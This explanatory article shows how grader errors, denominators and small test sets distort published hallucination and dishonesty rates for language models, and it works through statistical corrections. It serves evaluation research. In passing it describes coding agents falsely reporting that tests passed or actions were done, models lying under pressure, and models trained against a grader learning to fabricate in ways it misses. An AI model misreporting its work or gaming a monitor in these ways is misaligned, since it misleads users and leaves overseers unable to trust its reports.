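# Reliability of fabrication and honesty metrics for language models

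## What the rates measure and how outputs are graded

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make false statements, cite sources that do not exist, or report work they never did. To measure how often this happens, developers and outside testers run a model on a set of prompts and publish the percentage of bad outputs, usually called a hallucination rate or deception rate. There are too many outputs for people to read, so a second language model, the grader (also called a judge, autorater or monitor), usually labels each one according to written instructions. The grader flags an output by labeling it "fabricated" or "dishonest", and the published rate is the share of outputs it flags.

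In September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and reported rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on an "Internal hallucination benchmark", but did not define the test. OpenAI also stated that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. Since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9, both statements may come from the same test, in which case the 4.2% mainly measures how often the model misrepresents itself, not how often it gets facts about the world wrong. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that the figures dropped to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and were back at 4.2% and 12.2% by the next evening. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about the size of Astra's whole rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka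 Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card, the safety document a developer publishes alongside a model, does not give the number of test items.

Astra's 4.2% hallucination rate means that it makes things up about one time in twenty-four only if several conditions hold. "Hallucination" has to mean what the reader thinks it means, and the reader has to know what OpenAI counted and what it divided by. The test needs enough items, and prompts close enough to real use, for the rate to apply outside the test. The grader also has to be accurate or have a known error rate, and outsiders can rarely check this.

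### Fabrication, honest error and dishonesty

Fabrication is invented or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, whether or not the model "knows" the content is invented or unsupported. Most papers call this hallucination. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test built on long conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, gives the example of an assistant that tells a user to install pandas-pro, a software package that does not exist.

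An honest error is a false statement that agrees with what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, so a model that puts it at 10%, whoever asks and however they ask, makes an honest error.

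A statement is dishonest if it contradicts the model's own belief or what the model's record shows it did. For example, a model is dishonest if it answers "11.4%" to a neutral question and then writes "4%" in a press release because the user wants a low number. A coding agent is also dishonest if it reports that all the tests passed when its log shows it never ran them.

These categories overlap because fabrication concerns how a statement relates to the evidence, while the other two concern how it relates to the model's belief or record. The invented package may be an honest error or a lie, and we can't tell which from the output alone. Even a true statement can count as dishonest, because Ren and colleagues measure whether a statement differs from the model's belief. It does if the model consistently believes the 10% figure but writes 11.4% under pressure. Their full definition of lying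 also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they build that intent into the test scenarios and do not check for it in each reply.

Papers define "hallucination" differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a plausible but incorrect statement that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of cases in which the model answered when it should have abstained. In one of its tests, which has 100 questions with no supporting context, any answer counts as a hallucination, even a correct one. Fan and colleagues assess whether a claim has support and exclude reasoning errors such as 1+1=3. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts an existing distinction between factuality errors, which conflict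 with knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied text or instructions. A summary that adds a correct date missing from the original is factual but unfaithful, so a faithfulness test would flag it and a factuality test would not.

### Units and denominators

A rate also depends on the unit counted, which may be a single claim, a whole answer, a whole conversation, or a whole agent session, in which a model works through a task with tools. According to the news site Aigazine's report on OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are consistent. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 7.7% of ten-claim responses would contain an error (1 − 0.992¹⁰). Longer answers raise the response error rate even when the claim error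 rate is unchanged. Padding an answer with safe claims lowers the claim error rate without removing an invented citation.

Rates for agents can use a still larger unit, the whole task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and running a monitor over the results. The monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063% of tasks, and deception was only one of the kinds it looked for. One task can involve many actions and statements, so the same 34 flags would give a far lower rate per statement. Someone deciding whether to give a model a day's work probably wants the rate per task.

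A rate also depends on its denominator, the number that the count of bad outputs is divided by. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 45.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5 / 100 | 5% | How often a user who asks gets a wrong answer |
| Questions attempted | 5 / 55 | 9.1% | How often an answer, once given, is wrong |
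| Questions not answered correctly | 5 / 50 | 10% | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

A second model answers 90 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. Its error rate is still 5% of all questions, and 5.3% of those it attempts, but 50% of those it does not answer correctly. The last measure makes the second model look five times worse than the first, although it is more knowledgeable and gives users the same number of wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, as does the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate over all questions has a different weakness, because a model that declines every question gets a perfect score of 0%.

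Some outputs are left out of the denominator. Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims their system could both extract and verify, so a claim too vague to check is not counted at all.

### How graders reach a verdict

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code graders are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can grade free text, but their verdicts can change between runs. Human graders are slow and expensive, and testers mostly use them to check the other two.

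*Model Grading*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software Inspect, describes how the software uses a language model to grade answers. Inspect fills a template with the question, the model's answer and a criterion, and asks the grader to reason and then finish with C for correct or I for incorrect. It then takes the last such grade in the reply. If the tester chooses a panel of graders, more than half must agree on a grade. If the tester chooses no grader, the model under test grades its own answers. Inspect drops any item whose grade it cannot read from the metrics. If 5 of 100 outputs are flagged and another 10 have unreadable grades, the rate becomes 5 in 90, or 5.6%. There is little reason to think that the dropped items resemble the rest.

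**Comparison with a reference answer** suits short factual questions. The tester stores the right answer, and the grader decides whether the model's answer means the same thing. Errors or gaps in the stored answer can make the grade wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that an answer that fails an exact match may be valid but missing from the reference list, so a failed match does not establish a hallucination. Anthropic found a similar problem with numbers in a test called CORE-Bench, where the grading penalised "96.12" because the reference was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. CORE-Bench measures task success, but the same fault in a fabrication test would count correct answers as fabrications.

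**Checking against a source document** suits summaries, legal drafting and other work based on supplied material. The grader looks for support in the documents for each statement in the output. Artificial Analysis checks every piece of work this way in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. The method tests only whether the output is faithful to the documents, so it flags a true statement that they omit and passes a false one copied from a mistaken document.

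**Splitting a text into claims and searching for evidence on each** makes it possible to grade long answers that have no fixed reference. In the *HalluHard* system, a model extracts the checkable claims and writes web queries for each one in up to five rounds, deciding after each round whether it has enough evidence. The system opens full web pages and PDFs, keeps the most relevant passages (about 1,500 words), and gives two verdicts: whether the cited work exists and matches the citation, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The second check catches a model that cites a real paper but invents a detail of its contents. SAFE, an older and widely used system, reads only the snippets that a search engine returns. It may mark a true claim as unsupported if the support is in a table or a footnote, and an ambiguous snippet can lead it to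 accept a false claim. Reading full texts reduces both kinds of mistake, but every stage can still fail. For example, if the extractor garbles a claim, the later stages judge something the graded model never wrote.

One way to grade dishonesty is to compare what a model states with a belief elicited separately. The tester asks a neutral question several times to establish what the model believes, then puts the model in a situation that rewards saying something else. In the MASK test of Ren and colleagues, a grader reduces each reply to a definite position on the proposition, and ordinary code compares the positions. This method doesn't require knowing the true answer. The risk is that the grader reads an evasive reply as a firm assertion and records a lie the model didn't tell.

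**Reading an agent's full record** is a way to grade models that take actions as well as write text. Anthropic separates the transcript, which is everything the model wrote and every tool it called, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. When an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", for example, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A grader needs both to tell dishonesty from honest error. The agent contradicted its own record if it announced success after the booking tool returned a failure message, but it passed on a mistake if the tool wrongly returned a success message. OpenAI grades coding tasks similarly, counting false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work.

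### Grader verdicts against the truth

Each verdict is right or wrong, and it can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a flag on a clean output, and a false negative is a missing flag on a bad one. Here are 1,000 invented outputs, of which 100 really are fabricated:

| | Fabricated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Grader does not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
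| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true rate, written π, is 100 / 1,000 = 10%. The measured rate, p, is 135 / 1,000 = 13.5%. Sensitivity (Se), also called recall, is the share of fabricated outputs that the grader flags, 90 / 100 = 90%. Specificity (Sp) is the share of clean outputs that it does not flag, 855 / 900 = 95%. The false-positive rate is 1 − Sp = 5%. Some studies treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity is the specificity defined here, and vice versa.

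Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 / 135 = 67%. It depends on the true rate as well as on the grader. If the same grader checked 1,000 clean outputs, every flag it raised would be false. OpenAI reports that the top severity level of its misbehaviour monitor has only fired by mistake or in synthetic tests, so the precision of that flag outside those tests has been zero.

Many studies report only agreement, the share of all verdicts that are right, which here is 945 / 1,000 = 94.5%. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a grader that never flagged anything would reach 90% on the same outputs.

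A confidence interval shows how far a rate could be off because of which items happened to be in the test. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the underlying value in 95% of repeated samples. If a test with 500 items yields 21 flags, a rate of 4.2%, the interval runs from about 2.8% to 6.3% by the Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions. With 5,000 items and the same rate, it narrows to about 3.7% to 4.8%. The missing item count for Astra matters because the interval depends on it. Adding items does not correct grader errors, so a grader that wrongly flags 5% of clean outputs will do so at any sample size.

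### Human labels as a stand-in for truth

Filling in such a table requires knowing which outputs are fabricated. No list of these exists, so researchers have people label a sample and treat those labels as the truth. Anthropic describes human grading as the gold standard for calibrating model graders, but notes that raters disagree and that someone has to reconcile their judgments.

Disagreement between human graders can be as large as the rate being measured. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label just over 120 claims from ten responses about research papers, which took around ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. The students agreed on 93.5% of claims about whether the reference was correct and on 92.5% about whether it supported the content. When two yes-or-no labels differ, one must be wrong, so the students' average error rate on the content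 question was at least 3.75%. A flawless grader marked against one of them would appear to make mistakes at about that rate. The researchers used the students' consensus labels as their standard, which removes some of this error but keeps any mistake that both students made.

Stored reference answers are also human judgments, or depend on them. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that SimpleQA, a popular benchmark of short factual questions, itself has an error rate of about 3%. Dishonesty is even harder to label. A labeller can judge what a statement asserts and whether a log contradicts it, but can't look up what a model believes and has to work from the same elicited answers as the grader.

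## How grader errors change a measured rate

If we knew which outputs were fabricated, we would know the grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. We could then calculate the measured rate from the true rate, and the two would usually differ.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

A grader's flags come from two groups of outputs. Fabricated outputs make up a share π of the total, and the grader flags a fraction Se of them. Clean outputs make up the other 1 − π, and the grader wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two gives the measured rate:

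p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

The formula is much older than language models. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment now known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply the same relationship to graders and warn that an uncorrected rate is biased and has invalid confidence intervals.

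If a model fabricates in 2% of its outputs, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity will measure a rate more than twice as high. Of 10,000 outputs, 200 are fabricated, and the grader catches 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 clean outputs, or 294. The total of 474 flags gives a measured rate of 4.74%. Only 38% of those flags are correct, even though the grader judges 96.9% of all outputs correctly.

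The formula can also be written as p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)π. This is a straight line that starts at 3% and rises by 0.87 points for every point of true fabrication, so a model that never fabricated anything would still score 3%. The slope, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose flags are unrelated to whether the model fabricated.

A low measured rate limits how high the grader's false-positive rate can be. The measured rate equals the false-positive rate when no outputs are bad, and it rises with the true rate as long as the grader flags bad outputs more readily than clean ones. Under that condition, the false-positive rate can't be higher than the measured rate, sampling noise aside. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of replayed coding tasks, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.063% of the clean ones, though it may still have missed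 many bad ones. The 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra is much less informative. If the grader catches 90% of hallucinations, the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag is false, to 4.7%, if none are. If it catches only half, the upper end is 8.4%.

For rare behaviour, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. If the grader above caught every fabrication, the measured rate would rise from 4.74% to 4.94%, further from the true rate. If it instead produced no false positives, the measured rate would fall to 1.8%.

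### The rate at which the errors cancel

False positives push the measured rate up by (1 − Sp)(1 − π), and misses pull it down by (1 − Se)π. The two are equal when

π = (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

which here is 0.03 / 0.13, or about 23%. Below that point false positives dominate and the grader overstates the rate. Above it misses dominate and the same grader understates it.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are right |
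|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 13% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 23% | 23% | 90% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 97% |
| 80% | 72.6% | 99% |

At 23% the measured rate is right only because the mistakes balance. The grader is still wrong about 4.6% of the outputs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold, but they count correct answers as positives, so their numbers need converting. Their main example is a grader that catches 70% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Its measured error rate matches the true rate when the true rate is 25%. It would overstate a 5% error rate as 13% and understate a 50% error rate as 40%.

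A low published rate can still understate the true rate. The break-even point depends on the ratio of the two error rates, and it can be very low for a cautious grader. A grader that misses half of all fabrications and wrongly flags only 1% of clean outputs breaks even at a true rate of about 2%. If the true rate were 5%, the measured rate would be 3.45%.

### Why more test prompts do not help

A larger test reduces sampling error but not bias, the difference between the rate the grader would measure on an unlimited number of outputs and the true rate. In the worked example, the bias is 2.74 points.

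With 100 outputs, the 95% sampling margin around 4.74% is about ±4 points, which is larger than the bias. With 10,000 outputs, the margin is about ±0.4 points, so the interval runs from roughly 4.3% to 5.2%, well above the true rate of 2%. A larger test makes the published figure look more trustworthy but doesn't reduce the bias, so even a million outputs, with a margin of about ±0.04 points, would give the wrong rate.

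Lee and colleagues simulated this with the grader from their example, generating 10,000 tests of 1,000 outputs each at 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The ordinary 95% interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 rates, as expected near the break-even point.

Running the grader several times on each output averages out verdicts that change from run to run, but it doesn't remove mistakes the grader makes consistently. OpenAI's statement that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points therefore describes only the run-to-run variation. A rate could be perfectly repeatable and still be off by more than that.

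### Comparing two models

A common reply is that nobody needs the exact rate, because a buyer only wants to know which model is better. This works if the grader makes both kinds of error equally often on both models. The false-positive floor is then the same for both and drops out when one rate is subtracted from the other, leaving

measured difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

The Meta paper *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that testers should choose the grader with the highest Youden's J. In the worked case, models with true rates of 2% and 3% would score 4.74% and 5.61%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.87. Detecting it takes about 2.7 times as many outputs per model as with a perfect grader, because the gap is smaller and the false flags add noise.

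The slope can be much lower than 0.87. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade other models' answers to questions involving images, and its J was 0.44. At that slope, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 4.4 points.

Grader errors distort ratios more than differences, because the floor adds a similar amount to a low rate and to a high one. OpenAI's figures of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol look like a threefold improvement. If the grader had the error rates of the worked case on both models, the true rates would be about 1.4% and 10.6%, a more than sevenfold improvement. Without the grader's real error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the threefold figure understates or overstates the improvement.

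The better of two graders for comparing models can be the worse one for estimating a violation rate. Collot and colleagues describe two graders tested on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 8.3% were violations. The first had 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and the second had 57% and 92%. They prefer the first because its Youden's J is higher (0.61 against 0.49). But from their counts, the first grader would give a violation rate of 19.6% and the second 11.6%. The second is closer to the labelled rate, so it would be the better choice for publishing an uncorrected rate.

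All of this depends on the grader's error rates being equal across models, as Collot and colleagues note in their limitations. Suppose model A fabricates in 2% of its outputs and model B in 3%. The grader has 90% sensitivity for both, but its specificity is 97% for model A and 99% for model B, because it grades model B's writing style more accurately.

| | True rate | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Measured rate |
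|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 97% | 1.80% | 2.94% | 4.74% |
| Model B | 3% | 99% | 2.70% | 0.97% | 3.67% |

Model B fabricates 50% more often than model A but gets the better score. Even with 98% specificity on model B, its measured rate would be 4.64%, still below model A's. A one-point gap in specificity is enough to hide a one-point difference in true rates, and a tester would need many human labels to detect a gap that small.

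Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that grader errors reversed the ranking of two models in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then graded the reasoning with the final answer letter removed. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was wrong 23.4% of the time and Qwen 28.2%, but Mistral Large's grades gave error rates of 30.1% and 17.4%. This turned Gemma 3's true lead of 4.8 points into a 12.7-point lead for Qwen (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). Gemma 4's grades put Qwen ahead by 11.5 points, with an interval that also excluded zero. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each test answer, but this did not prevent the error.

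The cause was a difference in false positives. Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's. (Fiedler counts correct answers as positives, so this appears in that paper as a difference in sensitivity.) Graders favouring models from their own family can't explain this difference, since Gemma 4 31B also rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and under 3% of Qwen's.

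Biology was the worst of the four subjects that Fiedler reports. Two graders scored each subject, giving eight comparisons. In four of them, the uncorrected interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Two of those four were in maths, where the models were practically tied but grader errors produced a gap of about 4 points. In two other comparisons, the measured gap was within 0.1 points of the true gap, but only because the grader misjudged both models by nearly the same amount.

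I would not take four in eight as a typical failure rate, because the graders were weak (J between 0.09 and 0.67) and the grading task was odd. The graders had to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the right answer, but the answer key only records whether the model picked the right letter. If a model reaches the right letter through bad reasoning and the grader flags it, that counts as a false positive even though the grader followed its instructions. Still, a published fabrication rate can have the same mismatch between what the grader was told to look for and what readers think the rate means.

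### False flags in long answers

Many graders check an answer claim by claim, and testers often report the share of answers with at least one flagged claim. Each additional claim is another chance for a false positive. If the grader has 99% specificity on each claim and its errors are independent, a 20-claim answer with no fabrications has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of passing without a flag. The other 18% of such answers are wrongly counted as containing a fabrication.

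| Claims in a clean answer | Falsely flagged at 99% per claim | Falsely flagged at 97% per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |

To falsely flag no more than 1% of clean 20-claim answers, the grader would need a specificity of about 99.95% per claim. Checking that figure would take thousands of claims that people had confirmed to be clean.

Answer length alone can therefore make one model rank below another. Suppose that neither of two models ever fabricates, but one writes 5 claims per answer and the other writes 20. If the grader has 99% specificity per claim, it wrongly flags at least one claim in 5% of the first model's answers and 18% of the second's, so the more thorough model appears nearly four times as unreliable. If the tester instead reports the share of claims flagged, both models score 1%.

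If a grader wrongly flags 1% of supported claims, a clean 20-claim answer gets 0.2 false flags on average, whether or not the errors cluster. But clustering changes how many clean answers get at least one false flag. The share ranges from 1%, if a grader that misreads one claim misreads the whole answer, to 20%, if no answer contains more than one error. Real graders presumably fall somewhere between, since a page that fails to load could make several claims from the same source look unsupported at once.

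Whole-answer grading also hides missed fabrications. Suppose one claim in a 20-claim answer is fabricated and the grader catches only 60% of fabricated claims. It will still flag 67% of such answers, because it sometimes misses the fabricated claim but wrongly flags another. A tester who looked only at whole answers would count these cases as successes.

### Correlated errors and imperfect human labels

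A panel of graders reduces errors less when the graders tend to make the same mistakes. If three graders each wrongly flag 3% of clean outputs and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote wrongly flags only about 0.26%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still wrongly flags 3%, so the two extra graders add expense without reducing the error.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared the mistakes of pplx, one of the decision models it tests as graders, with those of the generative model gpt-6-sol. For each type of hallucination, it took the items that at least one of the two got wrong and calculated the share that both got wrong. That share ranged from 13% to 50%, and was lowest on the types where the decision models were strong and highest where they were weak. Adding a second grader to a panel therefore helps least on the types of hallucination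 where the decision models most need correcting.

Agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right, and disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five graders score the same feedback written for dental hygiene students. One grader raised hallucination flags that none of the other four corroborated. No dental hygiene expert has graded the responses, so these flags may be false positives, or they may be correct and the other four graders missed real errors. The study was a small trial of a screening procedure, and the researchers present the results as preliminary.

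Correlated grader errors also make the confidence interval too narrow if the tester treats them as independent. For example, if a stored reference answer is wrong and the tester samples the same question fifty times, the fifty false flags all come from one mistake. The effective sample size of such a test is closer to the number of different questions than to the number of outputs.

Human labels also contain errors, and Choi and colleagues point out that the same formula applies to them as to a grader's labels. Suppose that the labellers catch 95% of fabrications and wrongly mark 2% of clean outputs as fabricated. Of the 10,000 outputs in the worked example, they mark 190 of the 200 fabricated ones and 196 of the 9,800 clean ones. The human rate is therefore 3.86%, nearly double the true 2%, even though both of the labellers' error rates are lower than the grader's.

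Measured against these labels, a flawless grader would appear to have a sensitivity of only 49%. It would flag all 200 real fabrications, but only 190 of the 386 outputs that the labellers marked as fabricated. A grader that copied every human mistake would appear perfect and would report a fabrication rate of 3.86%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studies the equivalent problem in medicine, where language models supply the reference labels for testing a diagnostic model. It calculates the best and worst cases for apparent sensitivity and specificity, depending on how much the label errors overlap with the diagnostic model's errors.

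The grader from the worked case falls between these extremes. If its mistakes are independent of the labellers', its specificity appears to be 96.9%, which is almost exactly right, but its sensitivity appears to be 46% instead of 90%. Sensitivity is affected much more because fabrication is rare. The 196 clean outputs that people mislabel are a tiny share of the clean outputs but half of the outputs they label as fabrications. Correcting the 4.74% with these two figures would reproduce the human rate of 3.86%.

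Choi and colleagues show that the grader's true error rates can be recovered if the labellers' error rates are known and, among outputs with the same true label, the grader and labellers make mistakes independently. I doubt that their mistakes are often independent for fabrication, since an invented citation plausible enough to fool a human labeller may well fool a model too. If the labellers' error rates are unknown, one label per output is generally not enough to determine the true rate. In that case, Choi and colleagues suggest repeated labelling or expert adjudication, which costs more.

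### Using uncorrected rates to follow a trend

There is still a reasonable case for tracking a raw rate over time. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the measured rate rises linearly with the true rate, and the size of any change is off by a constant factor. A developer that runs the same grader on every new version can therefore see whether fabrication is getting better or worse without paying for new human labels each time. A bad correction can also make an estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In Fiedler's biology comparison, applying error rates measured on Qwen to both models gave an estimated gap further from the truth than the raw gap.

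Measured rates can be compared reliably only if the grader's error rates stay stable, and when the behaviour is rare, even a small change in them can mislead. For a grader with 90% sensitivity, if the true rate stays at 2% while specificity falls from 97% to 96%, the measured rate rises from 4.74% to 5.72%, which looks like a 21% increase in fabrication. If the true rate instead doubles to 4% while specificity improves from 97% to 99%, the measured rate falls from 4.74% to 4.56%, and the developer reports a small improvement.

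Several ordinary events can cause changes of this size. The company behind the grader may update it, or the tester may reword the instructions or change the mix of prompts. The new model may write longer answers or cite different kinds of source. Lee and colleagues likewise say that response length, style and prompt type might shift a grader's behaviour. A developer that rewards a model for avoiding flags during training may also teach it to fabricate less, or to fabricate in ways the grader misses, and the measured rate falls in both cases.

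Keeping the grader, its instructions and the prompts fixed removes some of these causes. Regrading a stored set of old outputs shows whether the grader itself has changed, but someone has to label some of the new outputs to check whether it grades the new model's writing the same way it graded the old model's.

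## Correcting a rate with human-labelled samples

If people label some of the outputs that a grader has also labelled, a tester can estimate how often the grader is wrong and remove the average effect of its mistakes from the measured rate. Statisticians call these doubly labelled outputs a calibration sample. The grader's error rates are estimates with their own sampling noise, so the corrected rate has a wider uncertainty interval than the raw one. When fabrication is rare, the interval can be so wide that the human labels alone would have given a more useful estimate.

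### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The measured rate is a straight line in the true rate, p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)π. To recover π, subtract the false-positive floor and divide by the slope:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* gave this adjustment for diseases. Suppose a grader flags 95 of 2,000 outputs, or 4.75%. In the calibration sample it flags 90 of 100 fabricated outputs and 9 of 300 clean ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated specificity is 97%. The corrected rate is (0.0475 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 2.0%.

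All three inputs are estimates. To get an interval, Lee and colleagues use the delta method, which multiplies the variance of each input by the square of how strongly the result responds to it, and then adds up the products:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/c + π²·Se(1 − Se)/f] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of test outputs, c the number of clean outputs in the calibration sample and f the number of fabricated ones. What Lee and colleagues call sensitivity is specificity here, but the formula keeps its form after the swap. In the example, the standard error is 1.24 percentage points. The 95% interval is 2.0% ± 2.4 points, or 0% to 4.4% after cutting it off at zero. (Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations to each count, a common adjustment for small samples, which brings the upper end down to 4.3%.)

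Nearly all of that width comes from specificity:

| Source of uncertainty | Outputs behind it | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 300 clean | 80% |
| Measured rate | 2,000 test outputs | 19.5% |
| Sensitivity | 100 fabricated | 0.3% |

A one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.1 points, while a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by 0.02 points. If the grader had wrongly flagged 6 of the 300 clean outputs instead of 9, the corrected rate would be 3.1%, and if it had wrongly flagged 12, the rate would be 0.9%. If it had caught 80 of the fabricated outputs instead of 90, the rate would be 2.3%, and if it had caught 100, the rate would be 1.8%.

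Labelling more clean outputs narrows the interval. With 3,000 of them and the same error rates, it runs from 0.7% to 3.3%. With only 300, it would run from 0% to 4.2% even if there were ten times as many test outputs.

Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of output. The tester labels a small pilot sample, perhaps ten of each kind, uses it to estimate the error rates, and then puts more labels where they reduce the variance most. In the example, a tester following the rule would label about eleven clean outputs for every fabricated one. But dividing the same 400 labels this way only lowers the upper end of the interval from 4.4% to 4.3%, because 400 labels are too few however the tester divides them.

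In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate they tried. They also tested the interval on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. It contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but its average width was 18 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. An interval that wide could not separate a 2% fabrication rate from a 10% one.

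### Prediction-powered inference

A sample with 100 fabricated and 300 clean outputs can't be a random draw from a model that fabricates 2% of the time, because finding 100 fabrications that way would take about 5,000 labels. Someone must have collected the fabrications from elsewhere or planted them. If the tester instead labels a random sample of the model's own outputs, they can correct the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

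Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's rate on the large set by subtracting the difference between the grader's rate and the human rate on the labelled sample. Suppose people label a random sample of 400 further outputs from the same model and mark 8 as fabricated, or 2.0%. The grader flags 21 of the same 400, or 5.25%, so it overstates the rate by 3.25 percentage points. It flags 4.75% of the 2,000 test outputs, so the corrected estimate is 4.75% − 3.25% = 1.5%.

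The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it can be noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone. Suppose people also marked 7 of the 21 outputs that the grader flagged. Grader and human verdicts then differ on 15 outputs, counting the other 14 flags and the one fabrication the grader missed. Subtracting the grader's verdicts from the human labels adds more noise than it removes, because there are 15 disagreements but only 8 fabrications. The 95% interval is roughly 0% to 3.6%, compared with 0.6% to 3.4% for the 400 human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that the corrected estimate is noisier whenever grader and human verdicts correlate too weakly.

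Tuning solves the problem. The same estimate can be written as the human rate plus an adjustment:

estimate = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on the test set − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

With λ = 1, this is the untuned method, which gives 2.0% + (4.75% − 5.25%) = 1.5%. With λ = 0, it ignores the grader. The grader flagged slightly more of the labelled sample than of the test set, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more fabrications than usual. The size of the correction should depend on how well a flag predicts fabrication. People marked 33.3% of the flagged outputs as fabricated (7 of 21) and 0.3% of the unflagged ones (1 of 379), a difference of 33.1 points. Chen and colleagues show that the best λ is this difference multiplied by n/(n + m), where m is the number of human labels. Here λ is 0.331 × 2,000/2,400, or 0.28, so the estimate is 2.0% − 0.28 × 0.5 points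 = 1.9%.

The interval is now 0.7% to 3.1%, about as narrow as 520 human labels would have given without a grader. The grader's 2,400 verdicts therefore narrowed the interval as much as around 120 more human labels would have.

### Other ways to combine the labels

Chen and colleagues compare these methods with an estimator based on the efficient influence function, which is used to find the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach with the available data. In the yes-or-no case, this estimator counts each flagged output as a third of a fabrication and each unflagged output as 0.26% of one, because people found fabrications in those shares of the flagged and unflagged outputs they checked. The grader flagged 116 of the 2,400 outputs, so the expected number of fabrications is 116 × 0.333 + 2,284 × 0.0026, or 44.7. That is 1.9% of the outputs, the same estimate that tuned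 prediction-powered inference gives.

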